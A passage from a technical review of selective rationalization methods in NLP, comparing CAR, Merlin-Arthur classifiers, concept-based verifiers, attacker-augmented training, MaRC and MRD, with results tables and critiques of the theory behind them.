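|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
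| Beer, palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
| Hotel, location | 48.6 | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 39.1 | 30.3 | 41.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 33.0 | 23.3 | 33.9 |

CAR came first on five of the six aspects, each time by less than four points, but lost on aroma by 17. The two-player method has a slightly higher average over all six, at 47.0 compared with 46.3. The paper reports no repeated runs. For each method, it gives the best test score among several settings that met the target length, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

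The beer results almost entirely measure how well a method finds praise. Of the 936 reviews annotated for appearance, 923 are positive, and the other two aspects are similarly unbalanced. A method could fail completely at finding criticism and still score well. The hotel test sets are balanced, with about 100 reviews for each label.

A second NeurIPS reviewer complained that the scores for the two-player method didn't match those that Lei and colleagues had published. Chang and colleagues point out that their models predict two labels instead of numerical ratings, which is harder. But Yu and colleagues also used two labels, so that doesn't explain why the two-player method reached 86.1% precision on appearance in their test and 72.0% in Chang and colleagues' test, where CAR reached 76.2%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues used larger networks and more than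 twice as many training reviews, and divided the ratings differently. Still, a stronger two-player baseline might have removed CAR's small advantage.

### What people could guess from the rationales

Chang and colleagues also showed rationales to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, with all the other words blocked out. They used 100 reviews from each dataset, half of them positive. A factual rationale succeeded if the worker guessed the true label, and a counterfactual one if the worker guessed the opposite label.

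On the Amazon reviews, where chance is 50%, workers guessed the true label from CAR's factual rationales 91% of the time for books and 88% for electronics. The post-hoc method scored 84% and 80%, and the two-player method 81% and 79%. CAR's counterfactual rationales led workers to the opposite label 68% and 63% of the time, compared with 59% and 57% for the post-hoc method.

For beer and hotels, workers had to guess both the label and which of three aspects the words described, so chance is one in six, or 16.7%. The table gives the success rates in percent:

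| Aspect | Factual: two players | Factual: post-hoc | Factual: CAR | Counterfactual: post-hoc | Counterfactual: CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 54 | 46 | 59 | 28 | 41 |
| Beer, aroma | 57 | 44 | 42 | 24 | 13 |
| Beer, palate | 50 | 35 | 68 | 25 | 43 |
| Hotel, location | 66 | 55 | 74 | 34 | 41 |
| Hotel, service | 71 | 76 | 78 | 35 | 36 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 40 | 24 | 52 | 6 | 8 |

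CAR again had the best factual rationales on every aspect except aroma. With 100 reviews, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, so the 18-point lead on palate is probably real, but the two-point lead on service may not be.

The counterfactual results vary much more. CAR scored below chance on aroma and cleanliness and no higher than 43% elsewhere, although the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab writes that these rationales fool people "with a very high success rate". Chang and colleagues suggest that comments on cleanliness are usually short and entirely good or entirely bad, so a clean hotel's review contains no complaint about dirt for the selector to find. The separate scores support this, since workers guessed the opposite label for cleanliness 62% of the time but named the right aspect only 13% of the time. The selector had apparently taken its complaints from other parts of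 the review.

The study's success rates combine genuine pros and cons with selections that merely mislead. The instructions warned workers that the blocks might hide a word such as "not" in "This is not bad", so that only "bad" remained. A counterfactual selector that does this earns a high payoff if it fools the discriminator, and the study counts it as a success if it also fools the worker, even though the reviewer expressed no criticism. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of selection was.

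### Why CAR did poorly on aroma

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result on aroma. The passages annotators marked often mix praise and criticism, so a selector that correctly keeps only the praise misses part of them. And when there isn't enough praise for the aroma to reach the target length, the selector fills the space with praise for something else.

The human study fits the second reason. Given CAR's factual rationales for aroma, workers guessed the label correctly 81% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-player method. But they identified the aspect only 48% of the time, compared with 70%, which suggests that CAR's rationales contained clear opinions but often about an aspect other than aroma.

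Mixed markings can't be the whole explanation, because a later method did much better on the same task. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) kept CAR's game and added two losses to the network that classifies the rationales. One encourages the network to compute similar internal features from the rationales and the full texts. The other encourages it to give each rationale the same label probabilities that a separate, pretrained classifier gives the full text. The selectors benefit only indirectly, through the improved classifier.

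These losses raised the F1 for aroma from 40.1 to 54.3 and its precision from 50.3% to 63.1%. F1 rose from 59.9 to 64.7 for appearance and from 50.9 to 51.7 for palate. A better training signal therefore recovered most of what CAR had lost on aroma, although the two-player score of 57.3 was still higher. The gains on hotels were small. For cleanliness, Huang and colleagues report an improvement from 31.2 to 33.7, but Chang and colleagues had reported 33.9 for CAR, so there may have been no gain.

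An independent comparison was less favourable to CAR. *Rationalization through Concepts* tested several methods on Amazon electronics reviews, using one unbroken 30-word span per rationale and marking the first 50 tokens of each list as evidence. CAR's factual F1 was 24.2, almost the same as the two-player method's 23.8. The two-player method with a complement predictor scored 36.0, despite training with policy gradient, which is usually noisier. CAR had the best counterfactual F1, at 32.2, compared with 23.6 for the best version of the paper's own method. However, that method has no objective for finding counterfactual evidence, so it is a fairly weak competitor.

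Having to select a single span may have hurt CAR, since Chang and colleagues let it choose several pieces. Still, its 15-point lead over the two-player method on electronics disappeared under a different setup. This is a rare direct comparison between CAR and a complement predictor, as Chang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Objections to the theory

One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether CAR needs an adversary. A simpler model would give the two-player method one selector for "pros" and another for "cons", and train both with a shared predictor. A reply from Chang and colleagues did not convince the reviewer that such a model would degenerate. The first-word/last-word code would work in it, with one selector keeping the first word and the other the last, but the paper doesn't test whether training would produce such a code.

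*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* credits CAR with stable training on large text datasets but criticizes three aspects of the theorem, mainly its independence assumption. This assumption fails for most real data, including CAR's own test sets. For example, a reviewer who calls a beer "murky" is more likely to call it "dull". If the assumption did hold, the game would be unnecessary, because a developer could model the data directly, for instance by counting words to find those that are more common in negative reviews.

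The theorem also assumes that each selector chooses words one at a time, ignoring context, which matters when one word changes the meaning of another. In the four film reviews, "good", "bad", "quite" and "not" each appear equally often with both labels, so the theorem gives the factual selector no reason to prefer any of them to a comma. A selector that reads the whole sentence can keep "not good" and win outright. The selectors in CAR's experiments do read the whole text, so they can use such phrases or hide the "not" in "not bad", and the theorem covers neither case.

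Finally, the theorem gives no quantitative bound. It describes ideal players and doesn't show how much information the rationales must contain when the players fall short of that, as real networks do. (Wäldchen and colleagues derive such a bound for their own game, without assuming independence.)

The protection against codes depends on a well-trained counterfactual selector. Suppose the factual selector keeps a comma in 90% of negative reviews, but the counterfactual selector has trained poorly and keeps one in only 30% of positive reviews, although it could do so in 90%. The discriminator learns to treat commas as a sign of a negative review, and the factual selector gets a payoff of 0.69. It would get only 0.64 for selecting "murky" against a perfect counterfactual selector, so a developer who looks only at the payoff would rate the commas above the real evidence. Using one network for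 both selectors probably makes such a gap less likely, because what the network learns in one mode can carry over to the other, but the label input still allows the two modes to behave differently.

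## What can be proved when the adversary selects text instead of reading the remainder?

The theorem behind class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR) assumes ideal players and words that occur independently of each other. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* keeps CAR's hostile selector but needs neither assumption. It proves a lower bound on how much the selected features reveal about the label, based partly on error rates that a developer can measure on a test set. (A feature here is any part of an input that a selector can keep, such as a phrase or a patch of an image.)

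### Two selectors and a "don't know" option

The name comes from Merlin-Arthur protocols in complexity theory, in which a verifier, Arthur, checks proofs from an untrusted prover, Merlin. The classifier has three players:

- The helpful selector (Merlin) keeps features that should lead the predictor to the correct class.
- The hostile selector (Morgana) keeps features of the same input that should lead the predictor to the wrong class.
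- The predictor (Arthur) receives one selection at a time, with no sign of which selector made it, and outputs a class or "don't know".

The predictor's loss combines its errors on both kinds of selection:

(1 − γ) × −log p(correct | helpful selection) + γ × −log [p(correct | hostile selection) + p(don't know | hostile selection)]

If the predictor, given a hostile selection, assigns a probability of 0.7 to "don't know", 0.2 to the correct class and 0.1 to the wrong one, the second logarithm contributes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Wäldchen and colleagues usually set γ above 0.5, which gives more weight to resisting the hostile selector.

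Completeness is the share of inputs that the predictor classifies correctly from the helpful selection. Soundness is the share for which the hostile selection does not produce the wrong class. Neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a "don't know" lowers completeness but not soundness, so a predictor that always abstains has 0% completeness and 100% soundness.

An example with photographs of boats and islands shows how the hostile selector makes a code unprofitable. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, but the helpful selector keeps a patch of sea from each boat photograph and a patch of sky from each island photograph. Training then proceeds roughly as follows:

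1. The predictor learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. Completeness is 100%.
2. The hostile selector learns to keep sky from boat photographs and sea from island photographs. The predictor gets all of these wrong, so soundness is 0%.
3. The predictor learns to answer "don't know" for both patches, which restores soundness.
4. Since the predictor can't tell which selector chose a patch, it also answers "don't know" to the helpful selector's patches. Completeness falls to 0%.
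5. The helpful selector can raise completeness again only by keeping something the hostile selector cannot find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

### Precision and information

To state what the game guarantees, Wäldchen and colleagues define the precision of a selection. Take the features that the selector kept from one input, and look at all inputs that contain the same features. Precision is the probability that such an input has the same label as the original one:

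precision = P(label of x = label of y | x contains the features selected from y)

Sea has a precision of 0.5 even while the code is working, because half of the photographs that contain sea show islands. Averaged over all inputs y, precision limits the uncertainty about the label. With H_b(p) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p,

information in the selected features ≥ H(Y) − H_b(average precision)

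With two equally common labels, an average precision of 0.95 guarantees at least 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

A developer can rarely measure precision directly. A selection large enough to indicate the class is usually unique in the dataset, so there are no other inputs to compare it with. A model of the data could estimate the missing cases, but its errors would carry over to the explanation. Completeness and soundness, by contrast, can be measured with only a test set and the trained players.

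### The min-max theorem

Call an input a failure if the predictor doesn't give the correct class for the helpful selection, or gives the wrong class for the hostile one. For a fixed helpful selector M, let

ε_M = min over predictors A, max over hostile selectors M̂, of P(failure)

ε_M is the failure rate of the best predictor against the worst hostile selector. By the theorem, some subset D′ contains at least 1 − ε_M of the data, and the selected features have an average precision of exactly 1 within D′. If ε_M is 0.02, the features determine the label within a subset containing at least 98% of the data.

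For the proof, let D′ be the set of reviews that remain after every failure is removed. Suppose that the helpful selector keeps a phrase from a positive review in D′, and that a negative review in D′ contains the same phrase. The predictor must answer "positive" to this phrase, or the positive review would have been a failure. But then the hostile selector could keep the same phrase from the negative review and get the wrong answer. The negative review would therefore have been a failure and been removed, so no such pair can exist in D′.

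The helpful selector can follow any strategy, but the hostile one must search perfectly. A perfect search is feasible for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 columns, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words from a 100-word review.

The proof also requires the predictor to judge each selection separately. In the debate scheme that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge receives arguments from both sides together, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset on which the guarantee then fails. Each item is a pair of numbers:

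| Class | Items |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8) |
| B | (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6), (9, 8) |

Every number from 2 to 8 appears once in each class, so seeing one number doesn't help to predict the class. Suppose the helpful selector always shows the smaller number of an item. The predictor then chooses the item with the largest sum among those that contain every number shown. For (3, 4), the helpful selector shows 3, which appears in (3, 4) and (3, 2), and the predictor correctly chooses (3, 4). If the hostile selector adds the 4, the two numbers identify the item. The predictor is always right, even though the helpful selector has shown almost nothing informative.

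### One fish or many fruit

The theorem covers only D′. Over the whole dataset, average precision can be less than 1 − ε_M, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with 14 imaginary images. In class A, six images each contain a different fish, and a seventh contains six different fruits. In class B, six images each contain one of those fruits, and a seventh contains all six fish. A selection consists of one fish or one fruit.

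The helpful selector keeps a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can, and the predictor answers accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded images, so the error is 2/14, or 1/7. Yet each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the class.

D′ consists of the 12 images with a single object, where any fish does indicate class A. The hostile selector cannot defeat the strategy on these images, because all the contrary examples are in the other two. Something similar could happen with text if many short negative reviews each name one off-flavour and a single long positive review lists all the off-flavours that the beer avoids. The hostile selector could then exploit those words in only one review.

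Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this imbalance. For a set of features F, such as all the fish, and one feature z in it, the program would compare two probabilities:

κ(z, F) = P(x contains z | x contains something from F, x in the other class) / P(x contains z | x contains something from F, x in the class that z indicates)

For a fish, the numerator is 1 because the only class-B image with any fish contains all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. The full definition takes the highest ratio among the features from F in each input, averages it over the inputs in a class that contain at least one such feature, and then takes the maximum over all choices of class and F.

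Complement control has the same weakness. If the selector removes one object from each image, 12 of the 14 complements are empty, and a complement predictor can only guess their class. It can still classify the two crowded images correctly, so its expected accuracy is 8/14, or 57%, which is close enough to chance that the selection looks nearly comprehensive.

Nobody can compute κ for a realistic dataset, but Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it is at most the number of different selections one input allows. For a 100-word review, this limit is 91 if the rationale must be ten consecutive words. If the rationale can be any ten words, the limit is 17 trillion, which is too large to be useful.

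They nevertheless expect κ to cause little trouble in practice, because a strategy based on an intricate set of features would be hard to find and would have to carry over from the training data to the test data. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023), Wäldchen argues that finding a feature set with a large κ is closely related to finding dense subgraphs, a computationally hard problem. This is reassuring about elaborate strategies, but such a set can still be easy to find in particular datasets, as in the fish example.

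### The bound for imperfect players

A second theorem allows all three players to be imperfect and applies to the whole dataset. Let ε_c and ε_s be the completeness and soundness errors in whichever class is worse, and B the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one. Then

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B))

The new quantity, α, is the hostile selector's relative success rate. It is measured only on inputs that contain a feature the helpful selector uses successfully for some class. On these inputs, α is how often the hostile selector obtains that class as a wrong answer, relative to how often the helpful selector obtains it as a right one. The hostile selector therefore only has to search about as well as the helpful one, not perfectly.

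The following values assume balanced classes and errors of 5% for both completeness and soundness:

| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 91 | 1 | 0.12 | None |

The measured errors are the same in every row, so a developer who knows only completeness and soundness can't tell which row applies. In the fish example, the bound is 0.36 and the true precision is 0.5. With more kinds of fish and fruit, the bound approaches 0.5, so nobody can improve the formula much in general.

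Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high if the two selectors use equally powerful algorithms, but they also give a case where it isn't. Each image in one class has a few bright pixels on a black background, and the values of those pixels add up to a fixed number. An image in the other class contains the same pixels among many others. In the first class, the helpful selector only has to keep the pixels that aren't black. To select matching pixels from an image in the other class, the hostile selector has to find a few that add up to the right number, which is an NP-hard problem. Soundness is then high because the search is difficult, even though the selected pixels reveal nothing about the class.

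Training can weaken the hostile selector too. Wäldchen and colleagues found that when the selector was a neural network, its training diverged once the predictor had become hard to mislead, and it needed time to recover if the predictor became vulnerable again. Soundness measured before the selector recovered would be too high. They therefore also tried an optimizer that searches for a misleading selection separately for each image.

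The theorem concerns true error rates, which a test set only estimates. With 1,000 test inputs per class and 95% confidence, the correction in the paper's appendix adds about 4.7 percentage points to each measured error. The test set may also differ from the real world. In one well-known set of photographs, water predicts "boat", so a selector could keep water and meet every requirement. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the bound for this case, in which a selected feature is either informative or more common with one class in the data than it should be.

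### Tests on census records and handwritten digits

In one test, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to get the players to discriminate by sex in secret. They first removed marital status and family relationship from census records. The predictor then had to accept only men, based on a single item from each record, while a penalty discouraged the helpful selector from showing the person's sex.

With no weight on soundness, the selector hid sex but signaled it with a code, keeping education for men and working hours for women. When training also required soundness of at least 90%, the same penalty no longer stopped the selector from showing sex. A penalty about three times as large did, but accuracy fell to 45%. With marital status and family relationship restored, accuracy reached 71% while the selector hid sex, mostly by showing family relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, because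 family relationship is itself informative about sex.

Methods that explain a finished classifier did worse in a comparable test. For each of six common methods, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a network to predict sex while keeping the method's relevance score for that item low. Every network was more than 98% accurate, compared with 75% without access to the item, yet none of the explanations strongly highlighted it.

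The other tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. These images are simple enough that the same selected pixels recur, so precision can be estimated directly. One selection from a "4" occurred in 13 images, all of them fours, and one from a "2" occurred in 16 images, all of them twos. In tests on twos against fours and sixes against nines, the measured precision was always above the theoretical bound. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but far below it for very small ones, partly because the predictor then tended to stop identifying one class.

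With five digits and no hostile selector, accuracy stayed high as the selections shrank, even though the selected pixels became uninformative. When a hostile selector was added, accuracy fell with selection size, as it should when the predictor receives too little evidence.

Wäldchen and colleagues take the MNIST results as evidence that κ and α are moderate in practice, but call for tests on more datasets. They tested only two pairs of digits and no text.

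### Evidence outside the selection

The bound concerns the features that the selector keeps. In the earlier example where every review contains both a lacing phrase and a head phrase, a helpful selector that keeps only the lacing phrase can reach 100% completeness, soundness and precision. Unlike the game with a complement predictor, this game does not penalize the selector for leaving the head phrase in the complement.

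Wäldchen and colleagues write that the best selection under complement control contains all the features that are "sufficient to decide the class", while the best selection in their own game contains "just the features that are necessary". They expect the first set to include the second. The word "necessary" is slightly misleading, because neither phrase in the example is strictly necessary. More accurately, their game requires enough evidence to decide the class, while complement control requires all the evidence that would have been enough.

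Complement control is more useful to Carton and colleagues' moderator, while a guarantee that the selected features are informative is more useful to an auditor who suspects that a company's classifier uses a code. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that such an auditor could check the predictor's soundness by running a separate hostile selector against it. The result would be convincing only if that selector were about as powerful as the company's helpful one.

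### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

The Merlin-Arthur game is hard to train on large images, and people find scattered pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the selectors choose from a list of concepts. A separate, frozen model first scores the image on each concept. Each selector then keeps a fixed number of these scores, and the predictor outputs one of many classes or rejects the input.

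For photographs, the concept scores come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the selectors keep 32 concepts. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, an object-based model supplies the concepts and the selectors keep 12. After training, the helpful selector needs only the concept scores, whereas the pixel version's published algorithm also gives the selectors the true class, which is unavailable for new images.

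The table compares this system with an ordinary image network, two classifiers that use concepts without a game, and the Merlin-Arthur game on pixels. All figures are percentages, and the first five columns of results show accuracy or completeness:

| Dataset | Image network | Linear concept classifier | Nonlinear concept classifier | Game on pixels | Game on concepts | Soundness, game on concepts |
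|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (scenes, 3 classes) | 97.9 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (scenes, 7 classes) | 98.7 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 81.5 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 15.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 |
| COCOLogic (photographs, logical rules) | 65.8 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 42.6 | 75.4 | 97.9 |

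Moving to concepts clearly makes the game workable on photographs. Some of its gain over the other concept classifiers on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may come from richer input, because the game's selectors could choose from all the concept scores while those classifiers received a reduced set.

A classifier can also achieve high soundness with low accuracy. The game on pixels scored 96.3% for soundness on CIFAR-100 but classified only 15.3% of the images correctly.

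To extend the theorem to many classes, Turan and colleagues treat each class as a two-way choice between that class and all the others. This makes the guarantee uninformative for ImageNet. With 1,000 equally common classes, even a selection that carries no information about the class has a precision of 0.998, because two random images almost always both belong to "the others". A completeness of 67% means an average ε_c of 0.33, so for a typical class the minimum precision guaranteed by the formula is no higher than 0.67. The guarantee is more informative for the scenes, which have three or seven classes and very few errors.

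Turan and colleagues don't claim a certificate for any of these datasets. They call the theory a "lens" and don't estimate κ or α. Precision can't be measured either, because CLIP's scores are continuous and two images almost never share the same selection. They also note that the explanations depend on the concept model's quality and any biases it has learned.

Another test measured reliance on shortcuts, using versions of the scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as a cube's grey colour, was associated with one class in the training data but not in the test data. When 1% of the training scenes lacked the shortcut, the game on concepts scored 97.1% on the three-class test and the nonlinear concept classifier scored 94.8%. When none lacked it, the game scored 94.2% and the nonlinear classifier 95.0%, contrary to the statement in the paper's text that the game had the highest test accuracy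 in every setting.

One would expect this pattern from the mechanism. The hostile selector can expose grey as an unreliable sign only if some training scene has a grey cube and a different label. Without such a scene, grey is a perfectly good feature in the game.

### Training the predictor to ignore an attacker's selection

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. They add an attacker to the two-player method, a second selector that searches the same text for words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review to make the predictor label it positive.

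Each round of training has two steps:

1. The selector and predictor train to predict the true label from the rationale. The predictor also trains to give both labels a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's words.
2. With those two networks fixed, the attacker trains to make the predictor choose the wrong label.

The 0.5 target means "don't know". It directly changes only the predictor, but the selector benefits because the predictor stops rewarding meaningless patterns. The attacker has a length penalty but no penalty for selecting scattered words, because Liu and colleagues expect meaningless patterns to be scattered.

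An obvious worry is that the attacker will find real evidence. A negative review may contain some praise, and the predictor would then learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. If praise appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, and the selector and attacker always pick it, the predictor's probability of "positive" given praise settles at

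(P₁ + 0.5 × P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

This is at least 0.75 whenever praise is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, so the predictor still interprets it correctly.

But the same formula applies to a code. If a comma appears in every review, P₁ and P₂ are both 1. When the selector selects the comma in positive reviews and the attacker selects it in negative ones, the predictor still gives "positive" a probability of 0.75, a loss of 0.42 bits. Evidence that never occurs with the other label has a loss of 0, so the selector should choose it when it exists. But the code would still have a lower loss than evidence that leaves more than 0.42 bits of uncertainty. CAR avoids this problem because its discriminator trains on the true class of the hostile selector's text, which would lower the probability to 0.5.

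The attacks suggest that the trained models did not converge on such a code. On the beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary two-player method. When the predictor also trained on the 0.5 target, the success rate fell to around 50%, about the rate expected from random answers. If the comma code had survived, the attacks would still have succeeded nearly every time.

The rationales also agreed better with human annotations. The table gives F1 with about 10% of the words kept:

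| Aspect | Two players | With attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

F1 also rose for all three beer aspects when the selector kept 20% or 30% of the words. Adding the attacker to a stronger method, in which the selector and predictor share part of their network, also improved F1 in all 12 settings, though by only 0.2 points for hotel location.

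Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, arguing that consistent gains across so many settings are unlikely to be luck. Those gains are reasonable evidence that the attacker helps, but with one seed the size of each gain is uncertain. On two graph datasets, where they averaged five seeds, the two-player method's F1 rose from 36.4 to 40.0 and from 43.2 to 44.6, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.8 points.

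They also compared their method with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. After fine-tuning, Llama did better than their method on beer appearance (F1 of 60.2) but worse on aroma (59.8) and palate (50.4). We can infer little from this about current language models, which are far more capable.

The method targets only correlations that selection creates. Liu and colleagues tested it on a version of the beer reviews from which earlier researchers had removed many of the correlations between aspects, so the results don't show how the attacker would perform when the data already contain misleading patterns. As in the Merlin-Arthur game, no loss depends on the complement. Recall on beer appearance rose from 37.6% to 45.8% with 10% of the words kept, but Liu and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could predict the label from the words left out.

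## How do later rationalization methods treat the unselected text?

In 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced an attacker that improved rationales, although no loss in their method depends on the unselected text. Other recent methods still use that text, but usually without a separate complement predictor. Two check the unselected text with the classifier they are explaining, and another bases the selector's objective almost entirely on that text.

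### An ordinary classifier as the third player

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, which first appeared in 2023, presents MaRC, a method for explaining a trained classifier. MaRC uses gradient descent to search for a good mask for each text, without a selector network. The fixed classifier serves as both predictor and complement predictor.

The mask gives each word a value λ between 0 and 1. The program uses these values to blend each word's embedding with that of a padding token, which the classifier has learned to ignore:

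rationale version = λ × word + (1 − λ) × padding

complement version = (1 − λ) × word + λ × padding

A word with a value of 0.9 is almost fully present in the rationale version and almost absent from the complement version. The program then minimizes

−log p(class | rationale version) + log p(class | complement version) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

The first two terms represent sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the penalties represent compactness. Each word's weight also raises the scores of its neighbours, to favour whole phrases. For example, a weight of 3 with a width setting of 4 adds 3 to the word's own score, 2.3 to the scores of adjacent words and 1.1 to the scores of words two places away. A logistic function turns each word's total score into its λ, and the smoothness penalty favours large widths.

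A fixed classifier can't learn a code, but it also can't be trained to correct its errors, so a mask can score better by leaving misleading words in the complement. The program adds random noise to both versions of the text, which makes this harder.

The test used film reviews and BERT, a pretrained transformer (the type of network behind current language models). Removing the complement term lowered MaRC's F1 against human annotations from 0.473 to 0.396 and its comprehensiveness score from 0.518 to 0.304. This is unusually direct evidence for a complement term, because the classifier and the rest of the objective stayed the same. The drop in F1 is more informative than the drop in comprehensiveness, because the classifier used to compute comprehensiveness also guided the search. MaRC is slow, and can take two to three minutes to produce one rationale.

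The authors of that paper, Brinner and Zarrieß, later trained a transformer to produce the masks directly. Training has four steps:

1. The transformer receives the full text and outputs class probabilities and a separate mask for each class.
2. The program uses the mask for the true class to build a rationale version and a complement version, as in MaRC.
3. The same transformer classifies both versions. The loss rises if it gets the label wrong from the rationale version, or if it gives the true class a probability above a set threshold from the complement version.
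4. The program updates the transformer through the first step only, so the transformer doesn't learn to classify the altered texts.

Brinner and Zarrieß call this self-training because the model's own classifications provide the training signal for its masks. One network fills all three roles. The blended masks let gradients pass through the whole process, so training doesn't need policy gradient.

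"Comprehensive" therefore means something different in the two methods. Yu and colleagues' complement predictor can learn to use any evidence left in the complement, whereas Brinner and Zarrieß's transformer can only detect evidence that it learned to use from full texts. Brinner and Zarrieß's approach is reasonable for explaining this particular classifier, but not for a moderator who needs to find every insult in a comment.

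The label also comes from the full text, so the method loses the "certification of exclusion" that made selective rationalization attractive, but it avoids losing accuracy by classifying short excerpts. On film reviews, its classification F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary BERT classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the difference to variation between training runs.

The second test used INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from research on invasive species, labelled with the hypotheses they address. The method had the highest comprehensiveness scores on both datasets, 0.851 for films and 0.697 for abstracts. This is partly expected, because its training reduces the probability that its own classifier assigns to the true class given the complement, which is close to what the score measures. Among the methods that had not trained on human annotators' markings, it also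 agreed best with the annotators.

Much of the improvement over MaRC may come simply from training one network on many texts. When each method kept as many words as the annotators had marked, MaRC's F1 was 0.423 on films and 0.351 on abstracts. A network trained to imitate MaRC's masks reached 0.534 and 0.402, close to the new method's 0.544 and 0.416. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that the quirks of individual masks average out over many texts.

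### Maximizing the change when the rationale is removed

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, removed the rationale's own prediction from the selector's objective. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the criterion behind the two-player method. Their replacement, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), trains the selector to maximize

D = average of Σ p(y|X) × log₂ [p(y|X) / p(y|R^c)]

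D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities given the full text and those given the complement, the unselected text. A single predictor, trained on both full texts and complements with the true labels, estimates both sets of probabilities. The program then holds the predictor fixed and updates the selector to increase D, subject to penalties on length and switches.

The argument for MRD starts from a distinction between text that causes the label and text that only correlates with it. Suppose a beer's brand influences both its taste and its appearance, and the annotator assigns the appearance label from the comments on appearance alone. Once the appearance comments are known, the taste comments add no information about the label, so removing them leaves the label probabilities unchanged, just as removing neutral text does.

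The paper gives probabilities for such a case, in which the appearance comment agrees with the label 90% of the time and the taste comment 75.6% of the time. They imply these values in bits:

| What the selector keeps | Uncertainty given the rationale, H(Y\|R) | Remaining discrepancy, D |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1.00 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.80 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Taste and appearance | 0.47 | 0.53 |

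The two-player method rewards a selector for moving from neutral text to taste, where it may get stuck. MRD gives no such reward, but the claim that it treats correlated text as noise doesn't always hold. In the last row, removing the taste comment after the appearance comment raises D from 0.33 to 0.53. Only the length penalty then discourages the selector from including taste, so MRD has the same problem with correlated text as the three-player game.

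With exact probabilities, D equals H(Y|R^c) − H(Y|X). The selector cannot change H(Y|X), so maximizing D is the same as maximizing H(Y|R^c), which an ideal complement predictor's loss measures. MRD's predictor also learns to classify complements while the selector makes this harder, so the two networks still have opposing objectives.

Yu and colleagues compare the complement predictor's output with the true label, whereas MRD compares the prediction from the complement with the prediction from the full text. MRD has no margin at which the reward stops growing. It also has no predictor that trains on rationales, which is the component that usually learns to read a code in the selector's choices. A developer who wants a label based only on the rationale would therefore need to train another network.

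Liu and colleagues tested MRD on beer and hotel reviews, using recurrent networks called GRUs and five random seeds. They kept the natural correlations between beer aspects in the data. The table gives average F1 with about 10% of the words kept. MCD, an earlier method from the same group, makes the prediction from the rationale match the prediction from the full text:

| Aspect | Two players | MCD | MRD |
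|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

MRD also beat MCD on every aspect when the selectors kept 20% or 30% of the words, although several gains were under one point. (A method that adds noise to rationales beat both on cleanliness at 10%, scoring 37.6.) An objective based on the unselected text can therefore work at least as well as one based on the rationale. But the comparison omits the three-player method, so we can't tell from it whether dropping the rationale's prediction helped.

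### Why the second piece of evidence is harder to find

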